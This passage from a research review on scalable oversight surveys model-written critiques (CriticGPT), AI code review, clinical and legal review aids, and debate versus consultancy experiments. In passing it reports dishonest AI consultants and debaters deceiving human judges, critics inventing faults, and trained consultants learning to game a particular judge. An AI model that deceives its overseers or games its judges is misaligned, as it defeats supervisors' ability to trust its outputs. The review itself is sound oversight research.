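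McAleese and colleagues also looked for the gap that Saunders and colleagues had found. They trained classifiers to tell whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critic still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. So a model's critiques can reveal bugs that its yes-or-no judgment misses.

### Thoroughness against invented faults

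A critique that lists more problems is more likely to include both real and invented ones. A critic that named 50 of the 300 steps in the trade log would have a good chance of including step 140, but it would also give the labeler 49 false leads.

McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off with a search that runs each time the critic writes:

1. The critic has to begin by quoting part of the answer. It writes four versions of its first comment.
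2. The reward model scores them, and the best two continue.
3. Each of these has to quote another part of the answer, again in four versions, and the best two continue. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques.
4. The search returns the critique with the highest value of r + λh, where r is the reward model's score, h is the number of quoted passages, and λ sets how much length counts.

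Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 2.0, and another has five comments and a score of 1.1. The shorter critique ranks higher when λ = 0.1 (2.2 to 1.6), but the longer one ranks higher when λ = 0.5 (3.6 to 3.0). The operator can therefore move from cautious to thorough critiques by raising λ, without training a new critic. McAleese and colleagues mostly used a setting that gave about four comments per answer.

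The CriticGPT researchers do not know which setting is best for labeling, because finding out would have meant collecting labels and training a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive. CriticGPT invented fewer bugs and raised fewer trivial complaints than ChatGPT, but at every setting it still did both far more often than people did.

Later models may still have this problem. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tests how well language models judge whether code meets its stated requirements without running it, and describes a systematic "overcorrection." It links the bias to prompts that ask for explanations and fixes. Some setups make invented faults almost certain. For instance, Saunders and colleagues' critic had to write a critique even when the summary was perfect, although users could consult a separate score to decide whether to ask for one.

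### What people added to the critic's work

In another part of the CriticGPT study, contractors wrote reviews starting from a form pre-filled with the critic's comments. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited them or added their own.

Contractors assisted by CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than unassisted contractors, meaning they left out fewer clear and severe problems. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Assisted contractors invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than unassisted contractors. Raters preferred the assisted critiques to the unassisted ones in 60% of comparisons, about the same as the 63% for CriticGPT's own critiques.

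The contractors thus mostly filtered the critic's claims. This was useful, because at a similar level of thoroughness the critic alone made more false claims, whatever the search setting. But the experiment gives little evidence that the contractors found problems the critic had missed.

All of these results measure the quality of critiques, and none shows whether anyone gave a correct verdict on the code. McAleese and colleagues mostly assume that people who see more of the problems will give better labels, which is reasonable but not guaranteed. They note that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels.

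They did test the assumption on difficult programming competition problems, where automatic tests show which solutions work. Contractors saw two solutions, one that passed and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the working one and could not run the code. The critiques did not help significantly.

One likely reason is that the critic's task was much harder than usual. ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve these problems, while the critic had one attempt to find the bug in a failed solution. The critic was also an early version without the search. A stronger critic might do better. Still, these studies measured verdicts against some standard only in this test and the comparison of summaries, and neither showed a reliable gain from model-written critiques.

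### Rechecking "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had already rated "flawless." Most of these answers did not involve code, so they lay outside CriticGPT's training, much as flagged inputs may lie outside an assistant's training. CriticGPT critiqued each answer, and when it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate exercise, a second contractor reviewed flawless-rated answers without any critique and gave 6% of them similarly low ratings.

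The 24% and 6% rates cover different sets of answers, so they don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as likely to find a problem. The 24% comes only from answers where the critic claimed a problem, whereas the 6% comes from flawless-rated answers in general. If the critic claims a problem in a share s of all answers, reviewers who recheck those answers downgrade 0.24 × s of the total. With s at 25%, that is 6% of all answers, the same as in a plain second review, but reviewers read only a quarter as many answers. With s at 80%, it is about 19%. McAleese and colleagues do not report s.

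Separating the two effects would require showing the critique to only half of the reviewers on answers where the critic claims a problem. If both halves downgraded 24% of the answers, the critic would be good at choosing what to recheck, but its explanations would add nothing. There is some evidence that the critic chooses well. When McAleese and colleagues put the answers with the highest-scoring critiques first, reviewers found more real problems and fewer invented ones.

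No one independently checked whether the downgrades were right, so some reviewers may have accepted a persuasive but mistaken critique. The recheck is still the study's most encouraging result for labeling, because people changed their verdicts on material the critic had not trained for.

### Developers reviewing code

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers, almost all of them working professionals. They planted 48 issues, ranging from clumsy structure to logic errors, in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews. They asked each developer to review one program without help, one starting from a ChatGPT review, and one starting from a review that covered every planted issue. This last review was presented as automatic, but the researchers had written it themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it. Both kinds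 of supplied review are critiques in the strict sense, because they point out specific faults in the code.

Developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised. They reported more low-severity issues with its help, but no more high-severity ones. They also mostly looked at the places its review mentioned, whereas without a review, different developers commented on a wide variety of places. This is a serious danger for labelers, because a critique that discusses a price quotation at step 12 of the trade log could draw their attention away from the advice at step 140.

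Even with the complete review, developers took as long as they did without one, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The programs were at most about 500 lines long, which a developer can read in full. Checking a reported fault should in theory be quicker than finding one, but the time saving may only appear when the material is too long to read in full.

This experiment used a version of ChatGPT that is now old, but *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests how well review agents find bugs, still cites the result as a reason not to trust generated reviews too much.

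Newer studies of AI code review mostly observe what developers do with the comments. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes suggested by AI agents and 56.5% of those suggested by people. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), which examines 54,713 comments by AI agents, cites earlier work in which about 60 to 70% of model-written comments stayed unresolved. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 54% of developers said that AI comments were incomplete at least half the time. Complaints about long or complicated comments were almost as common, so these developers met both sides of the trade-off between completeness and brevity.

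Adoption is a poor measure of whether a critique is right, since a busy developer may ignore a valid comment. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) assesses the comments more directly. ChatGPT reviewed 179 sets of code changes that people had already reviewed, and raised only 10% of the points they had made. It also raised many points they had not, of which about 40% were meaningful. This supports using both human and ChatGPT reviews, if someone has time to filter out the comments that aren't meaningful.

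The timing of the critique may also matter. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a trial at the company WirelessCar, where one version of a tool showed an AI review at the start and another answered questions on request. Developers generally preferred to see the review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Tufano and colleagues' results suggest a drawback to showing the review first, because it also guides where people look.

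### Critiques of clinical decisions

The strongest evidence that critiques can prevent mistakes in real work comes from medicine. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that the clinic operator Penda gave to some of its clinicians. The tool reviews a clinician's decisions during a visit and raises a red flag when it detects a likely serious problem. This too is critique in the strict sense, because the model reviews decisions the clinician has already made.

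Physicians who assessed the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The share of visits that initially drew a red flag fell from 45% to 35% during the study, so the clinicians seem to have learned from the critiques.

When GPT-4.1 rather than physicians assessed the visits, the reductions looked larger, at 19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment. A study using only model graders would therefore have overstated the benefit, at least for treatment.

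Choosing a treatment differs from assigning a label, and a clinician can gather more information by asking the patient. But the study measures errors in people's decisions, which most work on critiques of summaries and code does not.

### Recommendations with evidence in court

Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied a task that resembles labeling much more closely. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the court can rule for the other side by default, but a reviewer first has to check that the filings, about 55 pages on average, meet a list of legal requirements. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in such cases respond, so there is usually no opponent to point out what is missing. They examined 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented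 it.

Their assistant handles each requirement separately. It finds relevant pages, extracts quotations and tables, and discards any quotation it cannot locate in the filings. It then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied," with an explanation that cites the remaining evidence. This is not a critique in the strict sense, because the assistant proposes a label whether or not anything is wrong and does not respond to someone else's judgment.

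In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed up to 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. They had ten minutes per case. The correct labels came from a majority of three trained annotators. There were 204 case reviews in each group, with these results:

| Requirement | Defective cases, of 204 | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with assistant | Assistant's own accuracy | Time saved |
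|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the suit came in time | 32 | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% |
| Request matches the original complaint | 18 | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% |
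| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% |

On average, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and reviewing a requirement took 25.9% less time. The time savings were statistically significant for five requirements, where they ranged from 24% to 34%, but not for the two requirements with smaller savings. Four of the five with significant savings require the reviewer to search many pages for a particular fact. This fits the idea that help saves time when checking a passage is much quicker than finding it, and may explain why Tufano and colleagues found no time savings on short programs.

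Average accuracy is a rather incomplete measure here because defects were rare. Someone who answered "Satisfied" every time would also have scored about 94% without catching any defects. The published rates imply that students caught 67 of the 89 defects alone and 75 with the assistant's help, while the number of sound requirements they wrongly rejected fell by about half, from roughly 145 to 75. Most of the gain therefore came from fewer false objections.

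The assistant was right about 93% of the time, so a student who copied every recommendation would have done nearly as well as the assisted group. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, so they were not simply copying. But people working alone did slightly better on the items the assistant got wrong, which is a sign of over-reliance. There were few such items, and the benefit from the assistant's correct recommendations was much larger.

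The gains might differ in a real court. The staff there know the work better than students with 80 minutes of training, so they might need less help. But they spend only about four minutes on a case and have no such checklist, so they might benefit more. Like experiments on fact-checking, this one measures whether people reach the right answer. It is limited as evidence for critiques because the help included a recommended answer, and nobody tested the cited evidence without it.

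### People as the critics

In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) reversed the roles of person and model. A model drafts a detailed description of a short video, a trained person writes a critique of the draft, and the model rewrites the description to follow the critique. The person repeats this until the description is accurate, and a reviewer then checks it. These are critiques in the strict sense, but they help the model instead of the labeler.

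The finished descriptions averaged 405 words. Untrained workers writing from scratch produced about 110 words in the same time, roughly 15 minutes per video. On a scale of 1 to 5, the drafts scored 3.9, the untrained workers' descriptions 3.2 and the finished ones 5.0. The perfect score is weak evidence of quality, since the project's own annotators gave it to descriptions that had already passed the project's checks. The untrained workers also lacked the other group's training and detailed guidelines, so the critiques do not account for the whole difference.

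Cen and colleagues tested what makes a critique useful. They trained a model on drafts, critiques and finished descriptions, then measured how often it rated the finished description above the draft, where chance is 50%. With the original critiques, it did so 89.8% of the time. They also had another model damage the critiques before training. Leaving out the suggested fix reduced the figure to 67.2%, leaving out a necessary correction to 56.6%, and inserting a false point to 47.1%. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the critiques, the figure was 62.0%.

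False points thus did more damage than missing ones, which would favor a cautious setting in a search like CriticGPT's. But this may not hold for human labelers. A model in training learns from whatever critique it receives, while a person can delete a false comment, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors often did.

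## Reading-comprehension debates in which the judge cannot see the text

Experiments on debate usually measure the verdicts people reach, unlike most studies of critiques. They need questions that have known answers but that the judge can't answer alone, and researchers usually create them by withholding information from the judge. In an *information gap* design, only the debaters can read the text, so the judge learns about it only from what they write and quote. The hidden text stands in for information that an AI system might have and its supervisor lacks. For a labeler, it could stand in for the parts of a 300-step trade log that nobody has time to read.

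### Questions about unfamiliar stories

The main experiments of this kind use the same dataset. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, paid 22 writers to read texts of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and write multiple-choice questions with four options. Each question then went through two checks:

1. Five people had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and 5 more seconds to answer.
2. Three to five people read the whole text without a time limit, chose an answer, and said whether the question had a single best answer.

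Pang and colleagues kept a question only if most people agreed on its answer and considered it unambiguous, which left 6,737 of 7,620 questions. The *hard subset* contains the 3,360 questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong. Three new readers answered each question in a sample, and their majority vote was right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the rest.

Most of the texts are science fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s. They suit the design because general knowledge hardly helps a judge answer questions about the plot of an obscure story. Debate experiments keep two of each question's four answer options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time.

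### Debates with brief access to the text

The first experiments with these questions let judges look at the story briefly. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers. The writers wrote arguments of up to 500 characters, picked one to three short passages from the story as evidence, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The 194 judges had 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the story, some also saw the passages both sides had picked, and some saw the arguments as well.

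Judges did best with the passages and no arguments. On the roughly half of questions whose wrong option had passed both of the researchers' plausibility tests, accuracy was 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the passages added, and 71.7% with the arguments added as well. Of 91 judges surveyed afterward, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading.

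In that experiment neither side replied to the other, though replies are a large part of what debate is supposed to offer. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of counter-arguments. One question asks about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer is to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer was that bounty hunters typically want their captives undamaged. The counter-argument quoted the ship: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you."

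This time 16 judges, the better-performing half of a trial group, had up to five minutes per judgment and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% with both arguments and counter-arguments. Their rate of wrong answers was about three percentage points higher with arguments. These differences could easily be due to chance. When Parrish and colleagues gave judges a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, the rate of wrong answers was almost the same with and without arguments. Bad writing doesn't seem to explain the result, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and most counter-arguments responded to the opponent.

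### A debate with a hidden story

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judge could not read the story. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were on New York University's debate team, and six were members of the research team. The questions were hard and needed more than a sentence or two of context, so a single quotation would rarely be enough to answer them.

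A debate goes like this:

1. The judge reads the question and the two answers, and gives a probability for each.
2. The debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each has 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations. The software highlights quotations that match the story word for word, so the judge knows they are real.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, gives new probabilities, and decides whether to continue.
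4. If the debate continues, one debater replies and then the other. The judge sees both replies together, because the dishonest debater often takes longer to write and the delay could give them away.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the judge stops.

The judge's score is

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability the judge gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is 0.

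Suppose the judge is considering the question about the alien ship and starts at 50% for each answer, which would score log₂(0.5) = −1 whichever is right. After the opening statements, the judge leans 60% toward "masters." Stopping there would score −0.74 if that is right and −1.32 if it is wrong. The judge instead asks who the masters are. One debater quotes the line about questioning and examining, the other has no good reply, and the judge moves to 90%. Stopping now scores log₂(0.9) − 0.05 = −0.20 if "masters" is right and log₂(0.1) − 0.05 = −3.37 if it is wrong.

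Because the score is logarithmic, judges do best by reporting what they believe. A judge who is 80% sure and says so can expect a score of −0.72 before the penalty for length, while one who is 80% sure but claims 95% can expect −0.92. The penalty makes judges stop when another round would tell them little. At 90% confidence, the expected score is −0.47. A round that raised confidence to 92% would improve the expected score to −0.40, a gain slightly larger than the 0.05 penalty for the round. Without a penalty, the debaters could go on quoting until the judge had read the whole story.

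In the consultancy version, Michael and colleagues chose the consultant's answer at random and gave the consultant twice the space. They also ran both versions with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants, but the judges were always human.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
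| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, and debates took fewer rounds. The difference in accuracy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The consultancies also started months after the debates, with a somewhat different mix of participants, although the difference remained barely significant after correcting for who was judging.

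The average scores are worse than the accuracies suggest. Only human debate averaged above −1, the score a judge gets by saying 50% at the start and stopping. A judge who was right 84% of the time and always reported 84% would score about −0.63 before the penalty, so judges in human debates must have lost a good deal by misjudging how confident to be. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. That would matter to anyone who planned to accept a labeler's confident labels without checking them.

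GPT-4 was bad at both roles. It gave less than half as much new quoted material per round as people did, and often reused quotations. Judges were right more often when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), perhaps because its lies were easy to spot. Human consultants lied much more convincingly, deceiving the judge in 40% of the sessions where they argued for the wrong answer.

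### How much depends on the consultant

Judges were correct on 60% of the items where a human consultant argued for the wrong answer. Since the consultant did so about half the time and overall accuracy was 74%, judges must have been correct on roughly 88% of the items where the consultant argued for the right answer.

If an equally persuasive adviser were right 90% of the time, the judge's accuracy would be 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 85%, about the same as in debate. A judge who accepted every answer would do better, at 90%. Debate's ten-point lead therefore depends heavily on the consultant being wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues chose that rate to represent a worst case in which the adviser can't be trusted at all. It's a reasonable test for a model that might deceive people, but it probably exaggerates what a labeler would gain by switching from an ordinary assistant to a debate.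 *Open consultancy* describes an alternative in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues read all the human debates and consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and noted the causes, often several for one session. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to present important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side. In a third of the mistakes, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after changing their mind, so nobody could reply.

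In the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the most common problem (52%) was that the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. When asked for evidence on the other side, a consultant could say the story contained none. Similarly, with the trade log, a consultant arguing for "not advice" might quote 20 harmless steps and never mention step 140, whereas an opponent in a debate would have a strong reason to quote it.

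Michael and colleagues infer that debate should improve as debaters become more skilled, because honest debaters would miss less evidence. They also infer that consultancy should get worse with skill, because dishonest consultants would hide more. This is plausible, but dishonest debaters would also improve. The percentages are rough, because each protocol produced only about 25 mistakes. The researchers did not find a significant problem with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error nobody can locate. A short story probably gives debaters few chances to build one.

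### Debates between language models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a clear benefit from model debaters. They made their GPT-4-Turbo debaters more persuasive with *best-of-16*. The debater writes 16 versions of each argument, and a second model, which hasn't seen the story, picks the version most likely to convince a judge. The debates ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per debater per round. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked exact matches as verified.

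The researchers started with 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well the judges agreed with each other and explained their decisions, without using the correct answers. In the final test, these judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions.

| Help for the judge | Human judges | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The accuracy figure for humans without help comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the 28-point gain is approximate. Debate's lead over consultancy is better established. Khan and colleagues ran several smaller, earlier experiments with different prompts and word limits, and debate beat consultancy in every one that compared them. Human accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% in debates whose transcripts were fixed in advance.

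Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since a judge's questions ought to steer the debate toward whatever the judge is unsure about. If the same holds for labeling, a labeler could read a finished debate instead of waiting for replies, with no loss of accuracy.

The judges' confidence was more useful here than in Michael and colleagues' study. Setting aside verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Pooling several judges' verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%, so the judges' errors were independent enough for pooling to help.

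The 161 mistakes examined across both formats had much the same causes as those with human debaters. In 67% of the debates the judge got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations badly. In 74% of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge couldn't extract the key evidence from a consultant with the wrong answer.

### Does persuasiveness favor the truth?

Irving and colleagues' theory of debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, making both debaters more persuasive should help the honest one more. Khan and colleagues tested this with 20 debaters of different strengths, made from four models by varying how many arguments each wrote and how it revised them.

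First, the debaters competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers rated each one by how often it won, much as in chess, without using the correct answers. Then each debater argued against a copy of itself on new questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Stronger debaters were better at arguing for either answer, but their advantage was larger when they argued for the correct one.

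With consultants, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as they became more persuasive, because optimization helped consultants arguing for the wrong answer more than those arguing for the right one. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already argue well for true answers, so further optimization mostly lets them explore ways to deceive.

The main evidence for both trends comes from model judges. Khan and colleagues tried only two weaker pairs of debaters with human judges. People were less accurate with either pair than with GPT-4-Turbo. Their accuracy was about the same with both pairs, even though one had a much higher rating. This suggests that arguments that persuade models don't always persuade people. A company that tuned its debaters against a model judge would still need to check them with labelers.

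Debaters' skill might also explain why GPT-4 hadn't helped in the earlier study. Julian Michael, who led that study, told Quanta Magazine that results were starting to appear because the models had become good enough at debating.

### Training models to win

Best-of-16 picks among arguments but doesn't change the model that writes them. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to debate:

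1. The model first imitates transcripts from the two earlier studies, with human and GPT-4 debaters.
2. It then debates a copy of itself. At each of its turns, one side writes two versions of its speech, and the debate continues separately from each.
3. A judge reads every finished debate and gives a probability that each side is right.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write the version that led to higher confidence in its side. The larger the difference in confidence, the stronger the push.

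The judge was GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on people's verdicts from the earlier studies. The debaters' reward was the judge's confidence, so their self-play didn't need an answer key. On 433 new questions, the judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only imitated transcripts. Training consultants in a similar way made no clear difference to the judge's accuracy.

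During training, debaters came to quote almost twice as many words from the story. Consultants seemed to quote less, though the trend was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in a second speech had already appeared in the first. Debaters' win rates with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned what worked on the training judge in particular, which is an early form of judge hacking.

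Arnesen and colleagues also broke down debate's lead over consultancy, with these average accuracies:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Of the nine-point gap in accuracy between one consultant and a debate, four points come from considering the case for both answers and three from comparing the two cases directly. The debaters' replies to each other account for at most the remaining two points, some of which may come from the difference in training. One-round debates, which allow no replies, were as accurate as two-round debates.

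This is awkward for the theory, which relies on debaters exposing each other's false claims. Arnesen and colleagues say that either their debaters refuted badly or the judge didn't benefit from the refutations. The first explanation is quite possible, because the debater was a small model even by the standards of 2024. Still, the result means that a labeler might get most of the benefit of a debate from two independent cases, one for "advice" and one for "not advice," which are simpler to produce.

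### Why the later studies found a benefit

The two studies with null results differ from the later ones in many ways at once.

| | Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Up to 5 minutes | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Debaters | Hired writers | Hired writers | Mostly competitive debaters | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 |
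| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 2.7 on average | 3 |
| Judges | 194 online workers | Best 16 of 32 | 19 participants, with regular feedback | 21 selected from 30 |
| Debate compared with | The same quotations without arguments | The same quotations without arguments | Consultancy | Consultancy, and no help |

Michael and colleagues credit the longer debates, the judge's chance to ask questions, and the hidden story. Other results cast doubt on the first two. Khan and colleagues' judges gained nothing from asking questions, and their model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds. In the two-turn study, the second round didn't make human judges more accurate either. People might still benefit from longer debates, since they may follow a long exchange better than 2024 models did.

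Selecting good judges can't be the whole explanation either, because the two-turn study did that too. Verified quotations can't be the whole explanation, because judges in both null studies could click on a passage and see it in the story. Debaters' skill probably matters, because GPT-4 did badly in 2023 and accuracy rose with skill in Khan and colleagues' tournament.

Hiding the story makes a bigger difference than any of these. A judge who has five minutes to search the story can often find the answer without the debaters, but one who can't see it depends on them completely. Accuracy also has much more room to improve when the judge starts at 50% or 60% than at 75%.

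The last row of the table may matter most. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help a judge who already has both sides' quotations, and found that they don't. The later studies tested whether a whole debate, including quotations, is better than a consultant or no help at all, so both sets of results could be right.

One of Khan and colleagues' side experiments agrees with the null results. They gave a GPT-4-Turbo judge only the quotations, only the arguments, or both. It was most accurate with only the quotations and least accurate with only the arguments. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy because free text gave the dishonest side more ways to persuade. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses the same design, says that hiding the text makes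 the judge decide solely on the quality of the arguments, but this seems at most partly true of the judges in Khan and colleagues' study.

The opponent is still useful. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges were more accurate with debaters than with human consultants, even though the consultants revealed more of the story (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5%). Having someone on each side with a reason to look for passages that favor their answer seems to matter more than the amount of text quoted.

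### What a hidden story leaves untested

Khan and colleagues' human judges were right 60% of the time with no help and 88% with debate, but much of that gain may come from seeing any of the story at all. The study didn't test people with the quotations alone, so we can't tell how much of the 28-point gain came from the arguments. Parrish and colleagues did try this in the trial before their two-turn study, where judges first answered without the story and saw either the quotations alone or the arguments as well, but they used the trial mainly to select judges and set a time limit. A labeler can open the trade log, so the relevant comparison is a person with the log, a search box and limited time. The closest match is Parrish and colleagues' judges, who got 68% on many of the questions with 90 seconds and the story alone. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reports mixed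 results for debate when the judge and the debaters have the same information.

The design also equates expertise with having read a text. An AI system might instead reason better than its supervisor, or know things it can't easily cite. Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. both acknowledge this limitation, and Carro et al. created the expertise gap by using a stronger model as the debater instead of hiding a text.

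These debates also depend on evidence that debaters can quote and a program can verify. Without it, as Khan and colleagues point out, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. Trade logs suit such checks because a program can confirm that step 140 contains the words a debater attributes to it. But in 26% of the debates in their study that ended in the wrong answer, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. A labeler would face the same difficulty with an agent that never recommends a sale outright but steers the customer toward one over 50 messages, because no single passage would show the steering.

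Finally, every question had one agreed answer. Khan and colleagues used only questions on which all the unhurried readers had chosen the same option and called the question unambiguous. Michael and colleagues applied a similar filter, but their debaters still rated the official answer as completely arguable about 10% of the time. The researchers told judges to identify the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct, so even a doubtful question had a right answer for scoring, unlike the silent fund purchase.

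## Debates in which the judge sees the case or already has a view

A labeler can usually open the trade log, and may have an opinion about it before any debate begins. Judges in the hidden-story debates couldn't read the story and had no prior opinion about it. Access to the log should make lies easier to catch, but it also means a debate can add less. A prior opinion might protect a labeler from a persuasive liar, or stop them from listening to an honest debater. Researchers have mostly studied the two conditions separately, using model judges for debates over material the judge can see and human judges for the effect of prior beliefs.

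### Model judges that can see the whole question

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compares debate with other forms of help on nine sets of two-choice questions. On three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. On the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science, general knowledge and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model or one of three weaker ones.

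Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of question. But the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who answers alone is a more useful comparison. When the article was hidden, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than answering alone. All the judges did better still when they could read the article, even when the debaters were stronger models than the judge.

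When nothing was hidden, the results on text questions were mixed:

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Lower |

The researchers rely most on the results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which show a small benefit or none, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from. They also suspect that training prepares models to answer questions directly but not to judge debates, in which case human judges might do better.

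Researchers read 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. In 11 of the 12 about formal logic, the judge made a logical error, and the honest debater had often pointed out the real flaw. So pointing out a flaw isn't enough if the judge can't recognize it. In 6 of the 12 about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had picked a reading that suited its answer. A debater could do the same with a labeling guide that doesn't settle whether buying a fund without comment counts as advice.

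In real use, an adviser would normally defend the answer it believes. The researchers therefore also separately analyzed the sessions where the adviser's assigned answer matched the one it would have given on its own. On the text questions with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. Judges with a single adviser mostly followed it, so their accuracy depended heavily on whether it was right. Adding an opponent made judges somewhat less accurate when the adviser was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

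Adding an opponent is more worthwhile when the adviser is less reliable. If the adviser is right 84% of the time, losing one percentage point of accuracy on the items it gets right cancels a gain of 0.84/0.16 = 5.25 points on the items it gets wrong. If the adviser is right 60% of the time, the same loss cancels a gain of only 1.5 points.

### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a format closer to checking a classifier's label. One model proposes a solution and defends it. A critic decides whether to agree, then argues for its own view. The judge, a weaker model, sees the problem, the solution and the exchange, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy because the proposer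 doesn't have to argue for an answer it thinks is wrong.

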